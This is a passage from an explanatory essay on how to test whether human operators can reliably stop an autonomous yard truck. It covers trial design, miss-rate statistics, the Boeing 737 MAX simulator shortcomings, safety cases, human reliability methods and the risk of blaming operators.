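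The order of scenarios matters too. If every operator gets the easy hazard first, it serves as a warm-up for the hard one. The guide recommends giving each crew a similar range of scenarios in a varied order. It advises against assigning scenarios at random because, with only a few crews, one crew could get most of the difficult events by chance.

### Adding pressure

The pressures in the test should be ones that occur at work, at the strength at which they occur.

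| Pressure | How to stage it in the yard | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Competing alarms | Another truck's puddle alarm sounds just before the trailer appears | The operator deals with the alarm and does not look at the other pictures |
| Fatigue | The session takes place at the end of a night shift | The operator notices the trailer more slowly or not at all |
| Poor link | The simulator reproduces the worst delay and picture loss recorded in the yard | The operator takes an old picture for a current one |
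| Time pressure | Containers pile up, and the shift manager telephones to ask why | The operator waits to be sure before stopping the truck |
| Poor visibility | The scene takes place at dusk or in rain | The trailer becomes visible too late |

Some pressures should be tested together. Rain causes both puddle alarms and blurred pictures, so an operator who can cope with each separately has not shown that they can cope with both at once. But a scenario in which everything goes wrong at once may never happen on a real shift, so failing it is weak evidence that an operator can't do the job.

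The simulator must also behave like the real equipment. NUREG-0711 calls for the same displays, noise and lighting as in the plant, and for information to arrive with the same delays. A yard simulator with perfect pictures and no radio delay would give operators time they do not have at work.

### Scoring a safe outcome

The main score should be whether the robot ended up in a safe state, judged by a limit the assessor set before the test. In the yard, a trial could count as a success if the truck stopped at least one metre short of the trailer. The simulator can record this distance, so nobody has to judge whether the operator responded well.

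There also has to be a limit on needless stops. Otherwise, an operator who halted the truck every minute would pass.

The NRC distinguishes pass/fail measures, which determine the result of a test, from diagnostic measures, which help explain it. In the yard, situation awareness, workload and eye movements would normally be diagnostic. An operator who stops the truck in time but misjudges its position passes the trial, though the error still deserves attention.

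The limit can come from an engineering calculation, the performance of an existing system that everyone accepts, a group of earlier systems, or expert judgement. A calculation is best when one is available. The yard already has a calculated limit of seven seconds.

The plan should also state the number of trials and the reasons for excluding a trial. It is reasonable to rerun a trial if the simulator crashes, but not to discard a miss because the operator was tired when fatigue was a test condition. Guidance from a symposium of the systems engineering society INCOSE (2016) similarly puts setting the sample size and acceptance criteria before writing the test plan.

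NUREG-0711 also calls for a full rehearsal of the test with people who will not take part in the actual test, and for someone who did not do the analysis to check it. Members of the validation team must never have worked on the design, although they may work for the same company. This protects the test from designers who want to defend their work, but it gives less protection from managers who want to open the plant on time.

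### What robot operators face now

Organisations that run robots appear to have published very little about testing operators' competence under realistic pressure. Boardman and McNeish list acceptance testing of the system and training of personnel as separate ways to secure human control over military AI. A trial in which trained operators use the finished system would test both the system and the training.

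Uber's closed-course exercises before the Tempe crash are among the better-documented civilian examples of operator testing. But trainees on a closed course know they are being tested, so the exercises could hardly have shown whether the operator would still be watching the road on her 74th trip along the same route.

Public rules for remote operators, such as California's, contain little that assessors can use. An assessor who wants a realistic trial will probably have to design one, using the nuclear and aviation guidance.

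### The Boeing 737 MAX

A simulator test can mislead badly if it leaves out part of the failure. Boeing 737 MAX crashes off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019 killed all 346 people on board. The software involved, MCAS, used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to intervene when it went wrong.

MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It used only one such sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

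NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would act immediately to reduce the force on the controls and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", so it did not have to meet the stricter design requirements for more serious hazards.

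Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. The test pilots saw a wheel turning beside them, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. The airline crews had much more to deal with because the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The shaker began around take-off, before MCAS activated.

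The movement may also have been harder to recognise than Boeing expected. Boeing had assumed in its analysis that pilots would identify a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had a procedure for. But MCAS ran for about ten seconds, stopped, and started again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

Three crews faced this failure and responded differently. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew flying the same aircraft countered several movements before the captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor. He switched it on again, saw the problem return, switched it off for good and landed safely. The crew on the next flight countered more than 20 movements but did not fully correct the last few. For the crew in Ethiopia, knowing the procedure was not enough. They discussed the right switches and appear to have used them, but the nose was still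 heavy, and the flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact.

Boeing's own tests had also shown that a pilot might respond too slowly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in 2012 one company pilot, helped by good teamwork, had responded to a runaway stabiliser in a simulator in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would not recognise the problem quickly enough. Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing repeated in six internal documents that a response slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic, but that a typical response took about four. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

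Two responses, one of them very slow, are far too few to estimate how often pilots would be slow. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 99 percent. But the slow response was a strong reason to test more pilots, preferably airline pilots, with the complete set of alerts.

In September 2019, while the crash investigations were still under way, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said the FAA should require Boeing to consider how every possible alert might affect pilots' responses wherever the company had assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The FAA should require the same of manufacturers of other large airliners and tell foreign regulators about the problem. It should also develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules.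 Finally, it should set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent, and then require those systems to be installed.

The aviation industry addressed part of this. GAMA (2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes and sorted them into twelve topics, including assumptions about crews, response times and how to choose representative pilots. That review led to GAMA's 2025 guidance on choosing pilots.

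Besides better testing, a second sensor might have kept a single false reading from setting off MCAS, and the version on an American military tanker did use two. For trials, the case suggests that testers should stage the cause of a failure and let the simulator produce all its effects. If mud on a camera could make the truck overlook a trailer, the simulator should put mud on the camera, so that the operator also gets the blurred picture and the false alarms that come with it.

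### How many trials are enough

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of a miss, and the result of one trial does not affect another. The probability of completing n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the true miss rate were 5 percent, 59 trials would all succeed slightly less than 5 percent of the time, because

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

An assessor who sees 59 successes in a row can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 5 percent. To show a rate of at most 1 percent takes 299 trials without a miss. In general, the upper limit after n successes and no misses is

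1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

Operators are likely to pass only if their true miss rate is well below the limit. In the earlier calculation for the yard, about 9 percent of interventions came too late at 5 metres per second. Operators with that miss rate would have less than a 1 percent chance of completing 59 trials without a miss. At 3 metres per second, where about 0.3 percent of interventions were late, their chance would be about 84 percent.

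Even good operators can fail a test that allows no misses. A larger test can allow one or two and still support the same claim.

| Misses allowed | Trials needed to show a miss rate of at most 5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The assessor has to choose a row before testing starts. If a company plans 59 trials, has a miss and then extends the test to 93, it gets a second chance that the calculation does not include.

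These numbers also assume independent trials, and several trials by the same person are not independent. An operator who overlooks one low trailer is more likely than a colleague to overlook the next. Statisticians describe this with a within-person correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the operator's identity makes no difference and 1 if each person always succeeds or always misses. With m trials per person, an approximate number of independent trials is

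total trials / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ten operators do six trials each and ρ is 0.2, the 60 trials count as 60/2, or about 30, independent trials. With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 9.5 percent.

| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials (ρ = 0.2) | Upper limit with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 12 | 120 | 37.5 | 7.7% |
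| 20 | 6 | 120 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 4.9% |

Doubling the number of operators helps much more than doubling the number of trials per operator. With ten operators and this correlation, even an unlimited number of trials would count as no more than 50 independent trials, and the upper limit would never fall below about 5.8 percent.

The correlation is usually uncertain. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.2, ten operators doing six trials each would count as only 17 trials, and the limit would rise to 16 percent. The assessor cannot estimate the correlation from a test without misses, because every operator has the same perfect score. The estimate has to come from something else, such as how much operators differed in training, and the assessor should choose a cautious value.

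Aviation tests are much smaller than this. GAMA recommends three to five crews, in line with European guidance. If no crew misses a given hazard, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 63 percent with three crews and 45 percent with five. Such tests are better at finding serious design problems than at measuring how often crews miss a hazard. Five crews have a 97 percent chance of revealing a problem that affects half of all crews, but only a 23 percent chance of revealing one that affects one crew in 20.

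Nuclear researchers have looked for ways around the shortage of crews. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) describes validation as continuing throughout a system's life and discusses how to combine data from its stages. Experts at a workshop also discussed possible alternatives to traditional statistics (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2021). Combining data from different stages could also help a robot operator's employer, but results from before a software update may be a poor guide to how operators will cope with the new version.

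### A workforce or one person

A low average miss rate across a workforce does not show that every operator is competent. If 19 operators never missed a hazard and the twentieth missed every one, the average miss rate would be only 5 percent, but nobody would be effectively supervising the truck during the twentieth operator's shift.

An individual operator would need 59 trials without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that they miss at most 5 percent of hazards. At one trial per four-hour session, this would take about six working weeks. After dozens of staged trailers, the operator would also be much more alert to trailers than anyone doing the ordinary job.

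Shorter individual tests can still identify people who are clearly not ready. Someone who misses half of all hazards has less than a 2 percent chance of getting through six trials without a miss. But someone who misses 20 percent would do so about a quarter of the time, and a perfect score over six trials is consistent with a miss rate of up to 39 percent, so a certificate based on six trials should not state that its holder is 95 percent reliable.

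A large test across many operators can support the miss rate used in a safety argument, while a short test for each person screens out those who need more training. Staged failures in refresher sessions add to each person's record, although old results lose value as skills fade and software changes.

The size of the workforce also affects the calculation. If the yard employs only ten operators and tests them all equally, 60 trials without a miss support a limit of 4.9 percent on their average miss rate, because no operators are left untested. This assumes that each operator's trials are independent of one another. The 9.5 percent limit applies to everyone the yard might hire and train in the same way, so it is the better figure for a safety argument that must still hold when staff change.

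### When operators expect a failure

People who expect a failure watch for it, as the drivers in the Delft study may have done. The NRC warns that participants in any test may also try harder because someone is observing them. GAMA recommends that training not dwell on one alert shortly before the test, because crews might then anticipate the failure.

The objection is a good reason to distrust successes more than misses. If operators overlook the trailer when they know they are taking a test, they will probably overlook it at least as often at work. In the Volvo experiment, for example, many drivers hit the obstacle even though they knew they were in a study.

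Hiding the time and type of the failure reduces the effect but does not remove it. The assessor can also allow for it by requiring a lower miss rate in the test. Suppose operators miss hazards twice as often on a quiet shift as in the test. To support a limit of 5 percent on the miss rate at work, the test would have to support a limit of 2.5 percent, which takes 119 independent trials without a miss instead of 59. The factor of two is only an illustration, and a yard would need evidence from real shifts to choose its own.

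Testing people during their ordinary work may be the best way to get that evidence. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. The yard could insert a trailer into the live picture of an empty lane. An operator who noticed it would stop the truck and immediately learn that it was a test. If the operator missed it, the truck would continue safely along the lane. Operators should agree to such tests in advance without knowing when they will happen.

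The inserted image must never cover a real person or vehicle, and the yard should use it rarely enough that operators do not start to dismiss real trailers as tests. This method works only for hazards that the operator sees on a screen.

### Simulators and live tests

Operators know that nobody will die in a simulator, so they may take risks they would avoid at work, or stay calm when a real emergency would frighten them. The simulation may also lack commercial pressure. For example, an operator who immediately stops a simulated truck may hesitate at work if stopping would delay a train. The nuclear guide lists the absence of conflicts between productivity and safety as a possible difference between a test and real operation, and requires companies to document such limitations and their likely effect on the conclusions.

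Some of this pressure is easy to reproduce, for example by counting completed trips and having the shift manager complain about delays. Fear is harder to reproduce, but the assessor can compare response times in the simulator with those from real incidents or a test track, then widen the safety margin if people are slower outside the simulator. The main defect that the NTSB found in Boeing's tests was that they omitted a set of alerts, which a simulator could have produced without any real danger.

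Live tests show how the real brakes, radio link and cameras behave, but they can hurt someone. To reduce that risk, the yard can close a lane and use a foam copy of a trailer with a dummy behind it. If the operator fails to notice the hazard, the truck hits foam, so the trial can run to its end without anyone stepping in. A surgical team can use a tissue model, and a drone operator can fly inside a netted area. A weapon crew can track real aircraft with firing disabled.

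Repeated tests can also harm the people who take them. GAMA warns that pilots who face many demanding failures may become tired or lose confidence, and may later use a response from the test in a different aircraft where it is wrong. Yard operators who have just faced a series of staged trailers could stop the truck unnecessarily when they return to work. They need a debriefing that covers how rare such failures are, and perhaps a few ordinary rounds with a colleague before they supervise alone again.

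Most trials can take place in the simulator, with the rest on the closed lane to check that the simulator gives similar results. If operators take a second longer on the real equipment, the yard should find out why and correct the simulator before counting any more successes.

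## How an assessor weighs the evidence and decides

To decide whether to let the yard run its truck, an assessor needs to know the operators' miss rate in simulator trials, how often the truck will need stopping, how many missed failures people will accept, and whether operators will perform as well next month as they did in the test. A safety case brings this information together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

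### The operator's part of a safety case

HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) describes what such a case should contain for an automated vehicle: evidence about the vehicle and its work, the safety analysis, the tests and the safety management, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. It assumes that one organisation makes the vehicle and another operates it, as in the freight yard. Neither can complete the case alone, because the manufacturer knows how often the truck fails and the yard knows how often its operators miss a failure.

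Some of the most detailed guidance on safety cases for autonomous machines comes from the University of York. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) start from the claim that the machine is sufficiently safe throughout its working life, then argue separately for its safety inside and outside the conditions it was designed for. A human operator appears mainly in the argument for safety outside those conditions, as someone who may take over when the machine detects that it has left them.

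The yard truck does not fit this arrangement well. In one of the York examples, a robot's software registers a blocked path as clear, so the robot continues at full speed and hits the object. The flatbed trailer is a hazard of this kind, and the truck would never signal for help with it. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes a similar warning from the EU's data protection supervisor that many automated decision-making systems have no mechanism for deferring to a person in an unfamiliar situation, so nobody should assume that they will. The yard therefore has to treat the operator as a defence during ordinary work as well as in planned handovers.

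Hawkins and colleagues list five problems with relying on a person to take over: handover time, monitoring, competency, unsafe override and unclear authority. On handover time, they cite evidence that drivers can need around 35 seconds to steer steadily again, much longer than they need to touch the controls. The yard operator only has to press a button, but an assessor may need to allow closer to 35 seconds for a drone pilot who must keep flying after taking over.

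The table turns these problems into claims that the yard would have to support.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators know where the current version of the truck fails | Prediction tests on new scenes, with reasons | Confident wrong answers about a serious hazard |
| Operators have enough time to stop it | Measurements of visibility, speed, braking, response times and link delay | A hazard that comes into view too late |
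| Operators keep watching | Gaze recordings and staged failures during ordinary shifts | Long looks away from the screen |
| Operators stop it in time | Trials under realistic pressure | A miss rate above the agreed limit |
| Operators rarely override it when it is behaving safely | Counts of needless stops in trials and at work | Frequent needless stops, or one that creates a new danger |
| Operators can stop it without asking anyone | Site rules, and trials in which the shift manager objects | An operator who waits for permission |
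| These claims will stay true | Retraining records and comparisons of software versions | An update that nobody has trained for |

Every claim has to hold. If the assessor averaged marks across the claims, excellent knowledge scores could make up for a trailer that comes into view 1.4 seconds before it is too late to brake.

The yard would have to work out much of this for itself. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, part of York's online guidance, tells developers to identify the hazards that can arise when people and the robot interact, and the training people need. The centre links this objective to examples from factories, cars, healthcare and aviation. But its practical guidance on a related objective, finding out how such interactions make a system deviate from what it should do, said only "To be determined" in 2024.

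The underlying research has the same gap. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects that the York centre's predecessor supported. Only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, used a method for studying the whole work system, including the people, tasks, tools and organisation around the software. Preston and colleagues want a framework for human-centred safety assurance, but nobody had built one when they wrote.

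### Ranking the evidence

The most important claim about the yard is that operators stop the truck in time. The table ranks the evidence for it, strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator trials, checked on real equipment | An upper limit on the miss rate for chosen hazards | Operators know they are taking a test |
| Supervised service | Performance on real shifts | The worst hazards may never occur, and a colleague is present |
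| Incident data | Proof that operators can miss a certain failure | Failures that nobody noticed are missing |
| Knowledge scores | Ability to recognise a failure | Operators may still not see it or act in time |
| Training records | An opportunity to learn | They contain no measure of performance |

The order of the top two sources depends on how often the robot fails. At 20 failures per 1,000 encounters, 3,000 encounters of supervised service would include about 60 failures, as many as the smallest simulator test in the earlier calculations. Someone would have to go through the recordings to find the failures that the operator missed. If the manufacturer cut the rate to two per 1,000, the yard would need 30,000 encounters to see that many failures, and simulator trials would clearly be the better source.

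Some kinds of evidence count for much more when they are unfavorable. A year without a collision is weak evidence in the operators' favor, because the truck may have narrowly missed several trailers by luck. A single collision that an attentive operator had time to prevent is a good reason to doubt a perfect simulator result. Similarly, a confident wrong answer about flatbeds on a knowledge test should rule an operator out, while a right answer shows much less.

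Different kinds of test can also make up for each other's weaknesses. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places, recommends combining mathematical proof, simulation and physical tests, because physical tests are realistic but can never cover everything. Mathematical proof is of little use in testing an operator, but the yard can combine the other two by checking its simulator results on the closed lane.

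### Checklists and empirical tests

An assessor can check much of this with a checklist or by watching people work. Langer and colleagues compare the two approaches for the EU AI Act's oversight requirements. Using a checklist, an assessor might ask whether the overseer has received adequate training and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, the assessor records whether overseers catch the system's errors, and can compare several designs to find which one people oversee best.

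Checklists are cheap and familiar to auditors, but it is hard to know when one is complete, since it could also cover the skills overseers need or the longest time they may watch without a break. Only empirical tests measure whether oversight works, but they require people who know how to run them and interpret the results. Those results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests. Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about compliance will burden small businesses most.

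For robots, it would be better to require an empirical test whenever the safety argument relies on someone acting in time. One proposal is to add the test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result, but that rule would miss some of the worst cases. The Uber operator in Tempe had completed her training and had working controls, so a checklist could have given a clear and favourable result. The checklist would be better kept for things an inspector can verify by looking, such as the stop button and the rule on who may press it.

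Sixty sessions of four hours each would be a burden for a yard with ten operators. The manufacturer could divide the sessions among several customers and pool the results, provided that the customers' yards, screens and shifts are similar.

Langer and colleagues also point out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one possible. Agreeing on the miss-rate limit before the trials removes much of the freedom to justify an arrangement after the fact.

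Two relevant standards are under development, and neither gives assessors a settled test yet. One is a European framework for trustworthy AI. Its first part originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to ISS, the Serbian standards body, but oversight now has a separate part. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of that draft, has headings on the reaction timeframe, on what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, on overload, and on testing for automation bias. A duty to test for automation bias would go beyond the Act, which mentions awareness of it. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems, so it may be less useful for judging whether the person on shift is competent.

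The other is ISO/IEC 42105, international guidance on human oversight. It was an early committee draft when Langer and colleagues wrote. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) lists a later draft, with comments open until February 2026.

The European standard matters more legally. If the EU publishes it in its Official Journal, systems that conform to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the rest are developed in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

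### Human reliability analysis

When nobody has run trials, an assessor may instead receive an estimate from human reliability analysis. This method calculates the probability that a person will fail at a task, usually by adjusting a typical error rate for the working conditions. Nuclear plants have relied on such methods for decades.

One of them is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the American nuclear regulator. The NRC's step-by-step guide has five steps:

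1. Decide whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both.
2. Rate the conditions that affect performance.
3. Multiply the basic error rate by a number for each condition.
4. Adjust the result if the failure depends on an earlier one.
5. Apply a minimum, so that the estimate cannot become unrealistically small.

*SPAR-H*, an online summary, gives basic error rates of 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. The eight conditions used to adjust these rates include available time, stress, complexity, experience and display quality.

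The yard operator has to diagnose that the truck is not stopping and then press a button. If every condition is normal, the failure rates for these two steps add up to 1.1 percent. But no alarm sounds for the trailer, so an analyst might rate the display as "poor", which multiplies the diagnosis failure rate by 10, to 10 percent, or as "missing or misleading", which multiplies it by 50, to 50 percent. The yard can tolerate 5 percent, so the failure rate is acceptable only if the analyst treats the display as normal.

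HEART, which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams introduced in the 1980s, works in a similar way. The analyst picks the closest of several generic tasks, each with its own error rate, and then identifies conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, m, and the analyst judges what proportion, a, of its full effect applies. The estimate is the generic rate multiplied, for each condition, by

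(m − 1) × a + 1

A routine, rapid task that needs little skill has a generic error rate of 2 percent, and a shortage of time can multiply that rate by up to 11. Two competent analysts could easily disagree about how much of that effect applies in the yard, with one putting it at a tenth and the other at four tenths. The first would get a factor of 2 and an estimate of 4 percent, which is low enough, while the second would get a factor of 5 and an estimate of 10 percent, which is too high.

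The data behind the numbers have also caused concern. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, traced most of the SPAR-H multipliers to an older nuclear method. The NRC has acknowledged that analysts made inadequate use of human performance data, both to estimate error probabilities and to check the models behind them. It has since improved the evidence, and its staff have compiled a large collection of results from nuclear and non-nuclear work to support a newer method.

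Control-room methods may also suit learned systems poorly, because they mostly concern people who respond to alarms, follow procedures and have minutes to act. A yard operator has seconds to act and no alarm, and may face a failure that nobody has listed. A long run of successes by the robot also makes its next failure harder to catch, and neither SPAR-H nor HEART has a separate factor for that. HEART has a factor for long inactivity, but it raises the estimated error probability by only about 10 percent in the first half hour. In the Berlin experiment, 80 percent of the students who had only heard a warning missed the first silent failure. A calculation that started from 1 percent and rated most conditions as normal would have greatly underestimated that rate.

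These methods are still useful for planning. If the display has the largest effect on the estimate under every reasonable choice of labels, the yard should fix the display before it pays for trials. The calculation can also help the assessor choose which hazards to stage, but it should not replace the trials when the decision depends on whether the miss rate is 5 or 10 percent.

### How much credit process plants give an operator

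Chemical plants often avoid this false precision by using a fixed allowance. In layer of protection analysis, engineers list the independent safeguards against an accident and give each one credit for reducing the risk. They commonly assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, however good the operator is. They give even that credit only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment that has failed, the response is simple and practised, and the operator has enough time, commonly at least ten minutes.

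The yard operator would get no credit under this convention, since there is no alarm and only seven seconds to act. Even full credit would not be enough, because an operator who misses one failure in ten would leave two of the truck's 20 unstopped.

The convention is deliberately crude, and a yard with good trial results could reasonably argue for a better figure. But it rightly puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which should have measurements to support any claim of a miss rate below 10 percent for a person watching a screen.

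### The decision in the freight yard

The truck mishandles 20 of every 1,000 encounters. Suppose that everyone concerned has agreed to tolerate one unstopped failure per 1,000. The number left unstopped is

mishandled encounters × operator miss rate

so the operators may miss at most 1/20, or 5 percent. The assessor uses the upper limit on the miss rate from the trials, because the true rate could be that high.

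| Trials, all without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate | Failures left unstopped per 1,000 encounters | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 operators, 6 trials each | 9.5% | 1.9 | Refuse or restrict |
| 20 operators, 6 trials each | 4.9% | About 0.98 | Just passes |
| 60 operators, 1 trial each | 4.9% | About 0.98 | Just passes |

The ten operators in the top row stopped the truck every time. Their true miss rate may be far below 5 percent, but there were too few trials to show it. The assessor should explain this to the yard, because a manager who reads "refused" might send the operators for retraining they don't need.

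The yard could test more people or reduce the number of failures that operators have to catch. With a limit of 9.5 percent, the truck could mishandle up to about 10.5 encounters per 1,000. If half the failures involve low trailers and the yard keeps those trailers out of the truck's lanes, ten failures per 1,000 encounters remain, and about 0.95 go unstopped. The assessor could then approve the truck without another trial, on the condition that the yard keeps low trailers out of its lanes, if the tests properly represented the remaining hazards.

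An automatic stop would change the operator's job much more. If a separate laser scanner caught 18 of the 20 failures, the operator would have to stop only one of the remaining two. That role would be much easier to justify, although the two failures the scanner missed might also be the hardest for a person to see.

### What could overturn a narrow pass

A result of 0.98 against a limit of 1 leaves almost no room for error, and several of the assumptions behind it are doubtful.

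The number of truck failures is also an estimate. If the manufacturer counted 20 in a sample of 1,000 encounters, the true rate could be as high as about 29 per 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. Operators who miss 4.9 percent of those failures would leave about 1.4 unstopped. Multiplying the two upper limits is somewhat too cautious, because both are unlikely to be that bad at once. But with operators missing 4.9 percent, the yard would fail if the true rate were even slightly above the 20 counted, at more than 20.4 per 1,000.

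The calculation also assumes that operators do equally well on all the truck's failures. Suppose they miss 3 percent of hazards in daylight and 15 percent at dusk. A test with nine daylight trials for every one at dusk would give an average miss rate of 4.2 percent. If half of the truck's failures happen at dusk, when its cameras also struggle, about 1.8 per 1,000 would go unstopped. The trials therefore have to match the conditions in which the truck fails, which may differ greatly from its usual working conditions.

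The 4.9 percent limit for the 20 operators with six trials each depends on a within-person correlation of 0.2. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit would be about 8.4 percent and the yard would fail. This correlation does not affect the results for the 60 operators with one trial each.

If operators miss twice as many failures on a quiet shift as in the test, nearly two per 1,000 go unstopped. An operator who is asleep or absent 5 percent of the time uses up the whole allowance, even if they never miss a trailer while watching. A software update could change both numbers in the multiplication.

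An assessor should scrutinize the tolerable failure rate at least as closely as the trials. If the truck has 100 encounters a day, one unstopped failure per 1,000 encounters means one every ten days. That might be acceptable if nearly all of them ended in a scraped trailer, but it would be indefensible if one in 30 seriously injured somebody, because the yard would then expect about one serious injury a year.

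Hawkins and colleagues take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, and point out that the people who decide whether a risk is acceptable are often not the people who bear it. They want developers to document and communicate the basis for accepting a risk. In the yard, the workers who walk among the trucks should see the figure of one per 1,000, and how many injuries it could mean, before anyone approves it.

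With so little margin, an assessor would be right to refuse unconditional approval even at 4.9 percent. A sensible approval would cover one software version, one maximum speed and the conditions included in the trials. It would last until a fixed review date, and the yard would have to investigate every unstopped failure until then.

### Does the criterion shift blame to operators?

Critics object that testing operators makes them responsible for machines they cannot control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for operators in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with little real control can take the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight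 447. Public accounts of both focused on human error.

The researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Such policies can make a faulty system look acceptable, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash gives the objection some support. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame because she had not been watching the road. But she was the only one convicted, although Uber's weak supervision had also contributed to the crash.

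A competence test could make this worse, because after an accident a company could present the operator's certificate as proof that she was able to stop the truck and must have been careless.

The best reply is that a demanding test exposes jobs that nobody can do, which a written policy or a training certificate would not. When the truck in the yard travels at 5 metres per second, about 9 percent of interventions come too late, even from operators who are watching. Across 120 trials in total, 20 such operators would miss about 11 hazards. Because the misses would be spread across the whole group, it would be hard to blame individuals, and the yard would have to slow the truck or install an automatic stop. Green's own proposal would similarly require agencies to produce evidence that people can perform the oversight before they adopt an algorithm.

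That reply holds only if the organisation treats failures as evidence about the job. If the yard gave the same 20 operators six trials each and certified anyone without a miss, about 57 percent would pass by luck. After the others took a short course and tried again, about 81 percent of the original group would have certificates, but their miss rate would still be 9 percent. The yard would have credited or blamed the operators for their results without changing the truck.

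An assessor can guard against this by requiring the results of every trial, including those of operators who later left or retook the test, and by looking at the group's miss rate before anyone's individual score. The NRC's approach, in which a crew's failure in validation counts against the control room, is a good model. The assessor also needs the power to refuse approval, because if the organisation can overrule the result, the test may only document that a person was in charge.

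The approval can also protect operators. Liu and Xu argue that responsibility is clearer when people can prove they met their reasonable obligations at the critical stage. For the yard, the safety case should state that the approval allows for operators missing up to one failure in 20. Everyone who signs it then accepts that some misses will happen, so a single missed trailer is not proof of negligence.

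None of this excuses a poor design that the manufacturer could have fixed. The 2021 white paper on hazardous places recommends that a simpler component, which engineers can analyse, always check a learned classifier's output before it can control a machine's movements. If such a check would catch the flatbed at a reasonable cost, the yard should install it even if all its operators pass.
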